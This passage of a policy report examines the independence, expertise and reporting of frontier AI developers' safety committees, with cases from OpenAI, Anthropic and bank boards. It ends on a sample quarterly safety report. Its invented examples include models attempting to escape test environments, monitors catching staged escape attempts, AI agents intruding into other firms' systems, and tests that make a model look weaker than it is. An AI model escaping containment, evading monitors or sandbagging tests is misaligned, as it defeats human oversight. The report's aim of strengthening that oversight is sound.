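The percentage limit works poorly for AI companies because their largest investors often sell them computing power. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Even if Anthropic paid for all of it within seven years, that would be about $4.3 billion a year. This is well below the 5% limit, which is more than $14 billion because Microsoft's revenue is more than $280 billion a year. A Microsoft executive could therefore pass the business test at Anthropic. The investment wouldn't count toward the limit, because Nasdaq excludes payments that come solely from buying a company's shares.

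The independence rules are similarly lenient for customers. Anthropic's revenue was $35 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for its share sale. An executive of a corporate customer could therefore count as independent while that customer spent $1.7 billion a year on Claude. Both examples are hypothetical, since no supplier had a seat on Anthropic's board in October.

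Directors with AI businesses are already common, and OpenAI's SSC has two. Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, sells access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors through its Poe app. Zico Kolter co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests models for security weaknesses and has run a public testing contest with OpenAI. A delayed model could leave Poe with less to sell, and a request for more outside testing could bring Gray Swan work. The committee should know about both ties before it votes, though neither means that a director has voted in his own interest.

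A conflict of interest can also make a director too cautious. A director with a large holding in a competitor would gain from a delay, and the listing rules don't limit such holdings.

### OpenAI's two boards

Nobody on the SSC works for OpenAI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so he would pass Nasdaq's employment test. It is unclear from the announcement of his appointment whether he kept any financial interest from his time there. O'Brien reported that Kolter attended OpenAI's launch party in 2015, a social tie that no rule covers.

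The overlap between the boards is a bigger concern. When OpenAI's restructuring closed in October 2025, Kolter was the only Foundation director without a seat on the Group's board. Three of the SSC's five members still sit on both. As Group directors, they may approve its budget and product plans, then judge on the committee whether a model those plans depend on is safe to release. Their double role does let them learn of the Group's plans without having to ask. OpenAI could keep that benefit while limiting the conflict of interest by requiring a vote from at least one of the other two members, Kolter and Christiano, before the committee clears a model.

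The Foundation also has money at stake. When the restructuring closed, it held about 26% of the Group, worth roughly $130 billion. New share issues may have reduced that percentage since. If a delayed release took 5% off the Group's value, a $130 billion holding would lose $6.5 billion that the Foundation could have spent on grants. The directors wouldn't lose this money themselves, but they are responsible for it. A director could sincerely argue that releasing a model of doubtful safety would pay for a great deal of medical research.

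The legal protections could also change. An observer quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to modify their 2025 agreement if the company's structure kept it from getting a good price for its shares.

Christiano also has a conflict in the other direction, because he still advises the US government's centre for testing frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations and OpenAI matters in that role, so the government loses an experienced evaluator's help even with other companies' models. The recusal covers only his government work, and OpenAI hasn't said whether he will also step aside when the SSC considers test results from the centre, whose staff are his colleagues.

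In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Because these views are public, outsiders can at least compare them with what the committee allows.

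### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that this legal form leaves directors accountable only to shareholders. In 2023 the company therefore described a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that would choose some of its directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their successors in consultation with the company.

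The Trust is meant to have five members. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. The others who have joined since 2025 are:

- Richard Fontaine, a national security expert
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a specialist in law and international affairs
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*

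Christiano was one of the first trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government. The current trustees have broad experience with institutions, but thezvi thinks the group looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors, but that majority depends on a seat the Trust does not fully control. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the Trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

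Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose board nominees. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust has so much power over its board that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. As a result, an executive can help decide who fills the seat that could break a tie, even though the Trust was created to check executives.

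A vacancy can also undo a majority. In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, giving its directors a majority on Anthropic's board for the first time. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board split three to three between the Trust's directors and the others. Under the rules then in force, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

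Anthropic's safety and risk committee is better protected than the board as a whole. Its two members, Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, both owe their places to the Trust. The founders can't vote either of them out unless that member holds the seventh seat, in which case the nominating committee's consent matters. But if one member had to withdraw from a decision, the other would make it alone.

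### What Anthropic's share sale changed

Investors could originally override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described three ways to change the Trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree to a change. The trustees and directors could also agree to one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees, and the required majority would grow over time. The percentages were not public, which led one critic to title an essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

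Anthropic went public in November 2026 with a new structure that gives insiders more power. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. Any four founders can decide how to cast those votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If the founders can't reach a majority, the votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Employees have special shares that let them vote on certain matters. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Google and Amazon receive shares without ordinary voting rights.

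The sale made Anthropic's board more independent of investors but less independent of executives. The founders could outvote shareholders who objected to a costly delay. But if the Trust's directors blocked a release that the founders wanted, the founders and employees could try to change the Trust.

Even investors without votes can put pressure on Anthropic, because it has committed to buy so much from some of them. Its purchase and lease commitments total about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, about twice the previous year's revenue. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or rent out computing power, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public sale. Anthropic has enough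 cash for the coming year, but later payments depend on growth. Even a committee member with no tie to any supplier would know that a six-month pause could make those payments harder to meet.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Sarah Kreps, a technology policy professor at Cornell, said the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The committee should not have to rely on the chief executive's promise when that happens.

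### When founders hold most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half at Alphabet. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Zuckerberg could therefore remove the members of any safety committee that oversees him as Meta's chief executive. They would depend on him for their seats even if they had no job, family or business tie to him.

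Delaware's courts have long held that a director isn't dependent merely because a controlling shareholder elected them. Since 2025, state law has presumed in many conflict cases that a listed company's directors are independent if they pass the stock exchange's independence test. These rules are a weak guide to whether a director will block the release of a model the founder has announced, though they may be sensible for lawsuits over a merger.

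Alphabet's directors are in a somewhat better position than Meta's. Page and Brin would have to act together to control a shareholder vote, and neither is chief executive. If a committee wanted to stop a release that Sundar Pichai supported, it could appeal to the founders. A Meta committee could not do the same, because Mark Zuckerberg is both controlling shareholder and chief executive.

One safety benefit of founder control is that a founder can accept a delay that would get another chief executive fired. But founders can also use their votes to defeat investors who want more caution. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

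At a company whose founder controls the shareholder vote, an independent committee can investigate, refuse to sign a confirmation and explain its refusal in public, but the founder can still replace its members. The founder could limit this power by signing an agreement not to vote against a committee member during a fixed term, except for misconduct.

### The case against strict independence

Many people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or sell services to one. If a board excludes all of them, it may be left with directors who know and care less. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied American companies that new rules had forced to add outside directors. Financial performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where information was hard to get. Frontier AI companies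 surely belong in the second group.

That finding is about returns to the company, so it doesn't show whether outsiders are worse at preventing harm to the public. It also suggests making information easier for independent directors to get. Engineers can attend meetings and answer questions without voting. As for commitment, Christiano joined the SSC because he thinks the danger is acute, and the Anthropic trustees have no shares to motivate them either.

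A harder problem is that independent directors may have no allies. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 under a structure that gave its directors no duty to increase profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he was chief executive again five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capital investors and staff with valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. The board had the legal power to act but had not persuaded the people the company needed. A safety committee can reduce this risk by acting on limits that executives accepted in advance, since staff will more readily accept delaying one model under a known rule than suddenly losing their chief executive.

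### Safeguards to write down

The wording below supplies the independence test that the one-page charter refers to, and protects members after they join. The numbers are judgement calls.

1. No member, and no close relative of a member, has worked for the company in the past five years or holds shares in the company, a competitor or a major supplier.
2. No member works for, controls or takes pay from an organisation that invests in the company, competes with it, or does more than $1 million of business with it a year.
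3. Members serve a single fixed term of four years. Only a majority of the other independent directors may remove a member from the committee earlier, for written reasons that the company publishes.
4. The committee has a yearly budget for its own lawyers and technical advisers, none of whom may have worked for the company's executives in the past three years.
5. A member declares any interest in a decision and leaves the room for the discussion and vote. The minutes record the reason. If fewer than two members remain, the board's other independent directors fill the gap.
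6. The company publishes each member's jobs, investments in AI, past work for the company and nominator, and updates the list within 30 days of a change.

The first two clauses are strict enough to exclude D'Angelo while he runs Quora, and might exclude Kolter, depending on how much business Gray Swan does with OpenAI. A board that wants such a person's knowledge can invite them as a non-voting observer, or grant an exception and publish its reasons. Large companies tend to pay directors partly in shares, so the board would have to pay committee members in cash instead.

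A person who would need to recuse often is a poor choice for the committee, because a committee of three can't work properly if one member regularly misses decisions. Before appointing someone, the board should review their likely conflicts and count how many of the past year's decisions they would have missed.

The third clause protects a member's place on the committee but not on the board, because shareholders can still vote a director out. A staggered board, where only about a third of the seats come up for election each year, gives more protection, since Delaware law generally allows shareholders to remove its directors only for cause. Investors tend to dislike staggered boards because they make a company less responsive to shareholders, and Anthropic plans to adopt one only after most of its founders have left. A company that wants its safety committee to stay independent of investors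 could adopt one sooner.

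## Choosing members who understand the risk

An independent director may not know what to ask about a frontier model, so boards often recruit an expert. Research on banks suggests some caution, because banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis and did worse in it. A safety committee still needs experts, along with members from other fields who will question them.

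### What each kind of knowledge is for

Technical knowledge covers how engineers train and test models. Risk management covers how organisations set limits, check their controls and prepare for rare but very large losses. Sector knowledge covers the fields in which a model could do harm, such as computer security and biology, and the laws that apply to them.

Suppose executives want to let staff use a new model. In their paper, they report that the model completed 31% of a set of hacking tasks, below the committee's danger threshold of 40%, and never tried to leave its test environment in 300 sessions. These figures are invented, but real papers contain similar ones.

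| Knowledge | Questions a director could ask | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How many attempts did the model get at each task, and with what tools? Did it seem to recognise the test? | "One attempt, with the standard tools" |
| Risk management | Who chose 40%? If the monitoring fails, what else would stop the model? | "The launch team suggested 40% last month" |
| Security | Do the tasks include the steps that real attackers find hardest? | "They come from student competitions" |
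| Biology | Does the model help with the laboratory work that usually defeats beginners? | "We only tested factual knowledge" |
| Law | Whom must we notify if the model enters another firm's systems? | "We would look into that at the time" |

The technical question could overturn the paper's main result. If the model had a 31% chance on every task and each attempt were independent, five attempts would raise its success rate to 84%. In practice the model can't do some tasks however often it tries, so the true figure would fall between 31% and 84%. An attacker can try as often as they like, so the single-attempt score is the wrong one to compare with the threshold.

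Someone used to rare losses would look harder at the 300 sessions without an escape attempt. Even if the model tried to escape in 1% of sessions, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempt in 300, so the test can't rule out a rate of nearly 1%. If staff then ran 10,000 sessions a week, there could be almost 100 attempts a week, and the committee would want to know how many the monitoring would catch.

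Sector knowledge may be the easiest kind of expertise for technology companies to overlook. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes and rates corporate governance, separates direct expertise in AI from "ancillary" expertise in related subjects such as law and regulation. It estimated that technology boards were among the least likely to have ancillary expertise.

### Financial experts on bank boards

The best evidence on expert directors comes from *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014), which found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 crisis. Those banks performed slightly better than others until the crisis and much worse during it.

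An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), describes the method in detail. The researchers studied between 193 and 322 listed banks and similar firms a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. They counted directors as financial experts if they worked in finance, managed investments, had a finance job in another kind of company or taught a subject such as accounting or economics. Retired people could also count. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and more than a fifth of the firms had none. When the crisis began, two of JPMorgan's 12 independent directors were financial experts.

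Share prices in the sample fell by an average of 40% in 2007 and 2008. Firms with a proportion of experts on their boards one standard deviation higher fell about five percentage points more. This gap disappeared in the full sample once the researchers accounted for property lending and similar exposures, but remained among the larger firms. Large banks with more experts had also entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses. Firms with more independent directors, by contrast, had less volatile shares.

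These comparisons have the same weakness as the risk committee comparisons, because a bank that planned to expand into complicated products might have recruited directors who understood them. The researchers warned about this, although they found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve whatever they proposed.

Studies from other countries found a similar pattern. Apergis (2019), in *Financial Experts on the Board*, found that financial experts improved the performance of British banks but also increased their risk, especially at large banks. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. They found that more expertise on the board increased risk without improving performance, and suspected that overconfident entrepreneurs on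 the boards were the cause.

Having too many directors from one industry may be a problem. In *When experts become liabilities*, Almandoz and Tilcsik studied more than 1,300 American community banks over 17 years. Banks were more likely to fail when a higher proportion of their directors had spent most of their careers in banking, according to IESE (2016), Almandoz's business school at the time. The researchers expected the danger to be greatest where decisions were most uncertain, such as at fast-growing banks. Frontier AI developers are also growing fast and face highly uncertain decisions.

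Stulz and colleagues did link expertise to fewer bad loans, but only at banks that had chosen to have a risk committee. How much directors do may also matter. Christopher Ittner of the Wharton business school and a co-author analyzed survey data on 297 listed companies in 28 countries. Companies whose boards were more involved in overseeing risk had more developed risk management, which in turn was associated with less volatile share prices, the co-author reported in Board Agenda (2017). The companies described their own practices, so some may have overstated them.

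### Why an expert might accept more risk

In a 2011 summary of their work, Minton and colleagues suggested two reasons for their results. One is that experts understand how much shareholders can gain from risk. For example, a bank with $8 billion of capital might be offered a bet that is equally likely to gain $12 billion or lose $20 billion. On average the bet loses $4 billion. But shareholders can lose only their $8 billion, and depositors or the government's deposit insurance would bear the other $12 billion. Shareholders would therefore gain $2 billion on average, and a director who saw this and put them first would have a reason to vote for the bet.

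Outsiders can bear most of the loss when someone misuses an AI company's model, even though the company has no deposit insurance. A committee chartered solely to prevent severe harm should judge a model's release differently from a board that is maximising profit. Nobody has tested whether such a charter changes how experts vote.

The other suggested reason is familiarity. Someone who has worked with complicated financial products for years may be more willing to approve them. Similarly, a researcher who has seen dozens of models misbehave in harmless ways may regard the next case as routine. This could be good judgement, since most odd behaviour in tests does no damage, but it could also be habit, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

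Expertise seems more clearly useful when a question has a checkable answer. Minton and colleagues cite Agrawal and Chadha's finding that companies with more financial expertise on their boards had to correct their published accounts less often. A committee reviewing a model can apply this distinction by asking its experts to establish whether the tests were sound, then having all the members decide how much remaining risk to accept.

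### How many directors know about AI

Estimates of how many large American companies have a director who knows about AI depend heavily on what counts as knowing about AI. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) puts the figure at 68% of S&P 500 companies, while EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) puts it at 37%. Counts in The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) and in *Enhancing AI Governance*, by MSCI researchers Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood, suggest that few individual directors are AI experts.

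| Count | Companies with at least one | Share of directors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | 68% | About 20%, non-executives only | "AI skills", as judged by the shareholder advisory firm ISS |
| EY, 2026 | 37% | 5% | AI experience that the company mentioned to shareholders |
| The Conference Board, 2025 | Not given | 2.7% | AI expertise that the company disclosed |
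| Tufford and colleagues, June 2025 | 25% of 1,120 companies in rich countries | 2% | Substantial professional experience or an advanced qualification in AI |

Companies use the word "experience" loosely. The *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reported that nearly half of the Fortune 100 mentioned AI among their directors' qualifications, up from 26% a year earlier. The qualifications ranged from running a company that was investing in AI to completing a certificate in AI ethics. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, so some of the recent growth may come from companies rewriting the biographies of directors they already had.

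No American rule defines an AI expert. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a plan to make companies disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise. Banks had a similar problem because the Dodd-Frank Act required a risk management expert but did not define one, as an article in the Risk Management Association's journal pointed out (RMA 2020). The rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 do define the "financial expert" on an audit committee.

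MSCI's count is the strictest. Tufford and colleagues had three copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 model read each director's published biography and vote on whether it showed real expertise. A bachelor's degree or a seat on an AI company's board was not enough. Analysts who checked 254 biographies by hand estimated that the model was right 97% of the time. Even so, someone who had run a shop's product recommendation system might pass despite knowing little about whether a model could help make a weapon.

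The MSCI team also asked whether boards made use of their experts. To count, an expert had to be independent, sit on fewer than four boards, have a financial stake in the company or be due to acquire one, and hold a leadership role or a place on an important committee. Only 14% of boards had an expert who met every condition, and experts most often failed the last one. This suggests some companies appoint an expert mainly for show. A safety committee should ignore the financial stake condition, though, because its members should not own shares in the company.

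Few studies have tried to measure the effects of directors' AI knowledge. According to Business Chief (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2025 that companies with "AI-savvy" boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. This may be because successful companies find it easier to attract such directors. Profit is also a poor measure of whether a board prevents harm to outsiders.

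### One expert, several, or a staff

A board can add knowledge to its committee in at least five ways, and can combine them.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One expert member | Easy to arrange, and the expert has a vote | The others may defer, and the knowledge goes when that person leaves |
| Several expert members | They can disagree in front of the others | Few qualified people are independent of AI companies |
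| Training for all directors | Everyone can follow the discussion | Too shallow for challenging an engineer's test |
| Paid advisers | Deep knowledge of one subject, for as long as the committee needs it | They answer only the questions the committee thinks to ask |
| Standing technical staff | Time to check claims between meetings | They have no vote, and need executives to give them access |

Boards seem to try appointing a single expert first, but this has a serious flaw, because people can give too much weight to the opinion of someone they see as an authority. Nili and Shapira (2024) call this "authority bias" in *Specialist Directors*. One of their examples is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, even though an accounting professor chaired its audit committee. If the only machine learning researcher on a safety committee says a test looks fine,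 the other directors may keep their doubts to themselves.

Directors with very specialised knowledge, including AI experts, also sometimes become passive when the discussion leaves their field, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Motivations and Thinking Style*. On a safety committee, a researcher would then stay silent about the incident plan and a lawyer about the tests. The chair can counter both problems by asking the non-experts for their views first.

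Appointing a second expert helps if the two are likely to disagree, but former colleagues from the same laboratory may share blind spots. People who have worked for a developer know where problems tend to go unnoticed, but they may have friends on the team whose work they are judging, or hope to return to the industry. A sensible limit is to keep people who built their careers at AI developers to a minority of the committee.

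Knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. A director who last worked with models in 2023 would have known them mainly as chatbots and would ask what a model might say, but the incidents of 2026 involved agents that used computers and broke into other organisations' systems. Investors whom MSCI consulted in April 2026 said that a board's arrangements for continued learning mattered more than what a director knew on joining. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) reports that 54% of new directors were retired and their average age was 60.1. Retired directors have more time for the work, but they need a way to keep up other than through a job.

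Boards usually address gaps in directors' knowledge through training. Among S&P 500 companies, the share that combined internal and outside education for directors rose from 25% in 2018 to 37% in 2023, according to The Conference Board (2024). For a safety committee, outside teachers are better than the company's own engineers, who would be explaining work that the directors have to judge. In a useful session, members would try to get past a model's safeguards themselves, then read a test report and look for omissions.

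A permanent staff does the most to make up for directors' limited time. In *Captured Boards*, Nili and Kastiel (2017) argued for a "board suite", an office with its own resources to support outside directors. Two or three engineers who work only for the committee could rerun a sample of tests before each review. They should report to the chair, who should also set their pay, and the company should promise them access to models in training. Even then, staff may be reluctant to upset a company where they hope to work later, so the committee needs members who can tell when the staff have missed something.

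A frontier developer would probably do best to appoint two technical members with different backgrounds, train every member and give the committee a small staff. It can then hire advisers for subjects that come up only occasionally.

### An example with five seats

A hypothetical company trains two frontier models a year and sells them mainly to other businesses. Its board has adopted the independence rules from the previous section and now has five seats to fill.

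1. **Chair: a former head of operations at a nuclear power company.** She has shut down a reactor on incomplete evidence and defended the cost afterwards. She meets the charter's requirement for someone who has managed severe technical hazards. Because she knows little about machine learning, engineers have to explain their reasoning to her in plain language.
2. **A university professor who researches failures in language models.** He still publishes, so his knowledge stays current, and his laboratory takes no money from AI companies. He can tell whether a test measured what the engineers claim.
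3. **A former model evaluator from a government testing centre.** She has seen how several developers run their tests, and she knows the common ways to make a model look weaker than it is. She is there partly to disagree with the professor.
4. **A former security chief at a group of hospitals.** He has dealt with real intrusions from the victim's side. After the break-ins of 2026, the board wants someone who can judge what an escaped model could do to an ordinary organisation.
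5. **A retired judge who also sits on the audit committee.** She is used to questioning expert witnesses in fields she doesn't know, and she can draw on the company's internal auditors.

The board rejects two strong candidates. A well-known AI investor understands the field better than most of the five, but he owns shares in a competitor. A bank's former chief risk officer would bring experience of limits and controls, but the chair has much of the same experience, and the board prefers a second technical member.

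No one on the committee is a biologist. Questions about biological weapons are very important but come up only at certain reviews, so the committee keeps two biosecurity specialists on contract to attend those meetings. A company that sold models to laboratories should give a biologist a permanent seat, perhaps in place of the judge if another member could join the audit committee.

The first evaluator serves two years and everyone else serves four. After that, the two technical seats are filled two years apart, so one technical member has always joined within the past two years. OpenAI's SSC has a comparable mix. Its two AI researchers are Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano. The other members are a lawyer, a retired general and the chief executive of Quora, and none of the five has run a hazardous plant.

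Before confirming the appointments, the board can work through an old model review with each member absent in turn. If the professor is away, the evaluator can still challenge the hacking score. If the chair is away, the others might accept the 300 quiet sessions as proof of safety, because none of them has spent a career managing rare disasters. The board could fill this gap by hiring a reliability engineer for the committee's staff. It could also give the next vacancy to someone from aviation, where people have long experience investigating near misses.

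## Setting up regular reports, with cybersecurity as the model

Even a well-chosen committee gets most of its information from reports that the company's staff write. Boards already rely on such reports for cybersecurity, and regulators in the United States and Europe have written rules about them. The rules specify who should inform the board, and sometimes how often, but largely let each company decide what the reports contain. A safety committee therefore has to design its own report, and a useful one can fit on a page.

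### Why cybersecurity is the nearest precedent

Most directors cannot judge technical security work themselves, so they depend on the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for protecting the company's computer systems, who has an interest in making that work look good. The threats also change quickly, because attackers look for whatever the company has failed to protect and switch methods when it catches up, so a good result last year is weak evidence that the company is secure now. Boards long left cybersecurity to the IT department. In July 2026, the Irish government's cybersecurity centre was still telling company boards that the subject was no longer purely technical, according to Inside Privacy's *Irish NCSC Issues Cyber Governance Guidance for Management Boards*.

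Frontier models bring the same difficulties. Users keep finding ways past safeguards, and each new version can do things the last one couldn't. AI safety and cybersecurity also overlap. The theft of model weights is a cybersecurity problem, and in several 2026 incidents the intruder was an AI model.

The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker on incentives. A hacked company usually pays for repairs and lawsuits and loses customers, so its executives have commercial reasons to want bad news early. When a model harms a third party, the developer may pay little, so a safety committee may have to push harder to get bad news early.

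### What the rules require

| | SEC rule (US) | New York's Part 500 | EU's NIS2 Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Listed companies | Banks, insurers and other financial firms that the state licenses | Organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health |
| The board's duty | None directly; the company describes what its board does | Oversee the security programme and understand enough to do so | Approve and oversee security measures, and take training |
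| Reports to the board | The company discloses how the board learns of threats | Written report from the CISO at least once a year, and prompt reports on serious matters | No fixed schedule in the article on governance |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, but under review | Fully in force | In force, though some countries are late with national laws |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule in July 2023. The current wording, in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, requires a company to describe each year how its board oversees cyber threats, name any committee responsible and explain how that committee is informed about them. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* explains that, under a separate part of the rule, a company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that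 it is "material", which roughly means important to investors. The four days run from that decision rather than from the discovery of the incident, but the company may not delay the decision unreasonably.

The SEC dropped a proposed requirement to disclose how often the board discusses cybersecurity and how often managers report to it, as it explained in *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (Federal Register, 2023). Some companies had objected that so much detail would not help investors, and the SEC did not want to push companies towards one way of organising themselves. It also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise. KPMG's *SEC's final cybersecurity rules* lists this among the main changes from the proposal. The SEC had come to think that directors with broad experience of risk could often oversee technical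 subjects without being specialists. That view is reasonable for a board with a strong CISO, but it assumes the CISO's reports are good.

The SEC may change or drop the rule. In April 2026 five banking and securities trade groups asked it to rescind or narrow both parts, according to the law blog Free Writings & Perspectives. They argued that describing security processes could help attackers and that companies' disclosures had become boilerplate of little use to investors. In September the National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* predicted a proposal to trim disclosure rules, possibly including this one. By 23 November the SEC was reviewing its non-financial disclosure rules line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), but it does not seem to have published a proposal on cybersecurity.

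New York's rule is more useful to copy because it governs the reporting itself. *Section 500.4*, as published by Justia, requires the CISO to report in writing at least once a year to the "senior governing body", usually the board. The CISO must also report promptly on significant events and major changes to the security programme, as the law firm Carter Ledyard explains. Each year the CISO and the top executive sign a statement to the regulator that the firm materially complied. If it didn't, they must identify the gaps and say when the firm will close them or confirm that it has, according to Data Protection Report. New York phased in its 2023 amendments, and *23 NYCRR 500 for Hudson Valley Insurance Agencies and Financial Services*, a consultant's guide from February (Venuto, 2026), described them as fully in effect.

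The EU puts duties on directors as well as on companies. Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires member states to ensure that "management bodies" approve security measures, oversee them and can be held liable for breaches. Members of these bodies must also take training, which is meant to teach them enough to identify and assess cyber risks (DLA Piper, 2025). National penalties can be small. In Bulgaria, board members have faced personal fines of up to €5,000 since June 2026, according to *NIS2 latest news* (2026), a summary by the software vendor Passwork. The summary also lists four countries that still had no national law.

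None of these rules covers the main dangers of frontier models. The SEC's rule applies to Alphabet, Meta, Nvidia and now Anthropic, but it defines an incident as something that jeopardises the company's own systems or the information in them. If a developer's model broke into a hospital's network without affecting the developer's systems, the developer might have nothing to disclose under that definition.

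### What boards have got from cyber oversight

The audit committee usually oversees cybersecurity because, as *What is the role of the board-level technology committee?* points out, most companies have no dedicated committee for technology risks. It is harder to establish how often CISOs report. Many large companies describe quarterly briefings in their annual reports, but the SEC dropped its proposal to make companies disclose how often boards are briefed, so those that don't may be briefing their boards monthly or hardly at all.

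Researchers have mostly studied committees rather than reports. In the best-known study, *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches*, Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues (2018) found that companies with a technology committee were more likely to report a breach in a given year than companies without one. The link came mainly from recently formed committees and from attacks by outsiders, and it weakened as committees grew older.

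One explanation is that these companies noticed more of their breaches. Suppose one company suffers ten break-ins and notices three, while another suffers six and notices five. The second is safer and better run, yet it reports more breaches. In *Identifying Data Breaches Timely*, Xu, Liu and Li (2023) found that companies with technology committees identified breaches faster, which offers some support for this explanation. They still had to rule out other differences between companies with and without these committees.

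The causation could also run the other way, with a board setting up a committee because hackers have already broken in. *Cybersecurity Breaches and the Role of Information Technology Governance*, a summary by the American Accounting Association, reports that companies with past breaches were more likely to write technology duties into their audit committees' charters. Both explanations are probably true of some companies, and we can't tell them apart from the number of reported breaches.

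Higgs and colleagues also found that share prices fell less after an outside attack if the company had a technology committee. Investors apparently found the committee reassuring, but this doesn't show that the attacks did less damage.

National figures are just as hard to interpret. Public companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011 and 188 in 2021, according to the Federal Register, which also cites evidence that companies underreport. More attacks, better detection and greater openness could each have contributed to the rise.

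A rising number of incidents at an AI company is poor grounds for blaming the safety team. Directors who react angrily to each increase will teach staff to look less carefully. Directors also need to measure how well staff detect incidents, and the simplest way is to plant some and count how many the staff find.

### A one-page quarterly safety report

The report below is for the hypothetical company from the previous section, and all its figures are invented. A "session" is one continuous piece of work by a model inside the company, and an "unauthorised action" is anything a model does outside the permissions staff gave it.

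| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit | Does it carry over from cybersecurity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hacking tasks that the most capable model completed, with five attempts at each | 29% | 36% | Below 40% | No |
| 2. Beginners, out of 40, who planned a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, with the model's help and without it | 10 and 9 | 12 and 9 | Gap below 4 | No |
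| 3. Escape attempts that testers staged and monitors caught | 46 of 50 | 47 of 50 | At least 45 | Yes, from simulated attacks |
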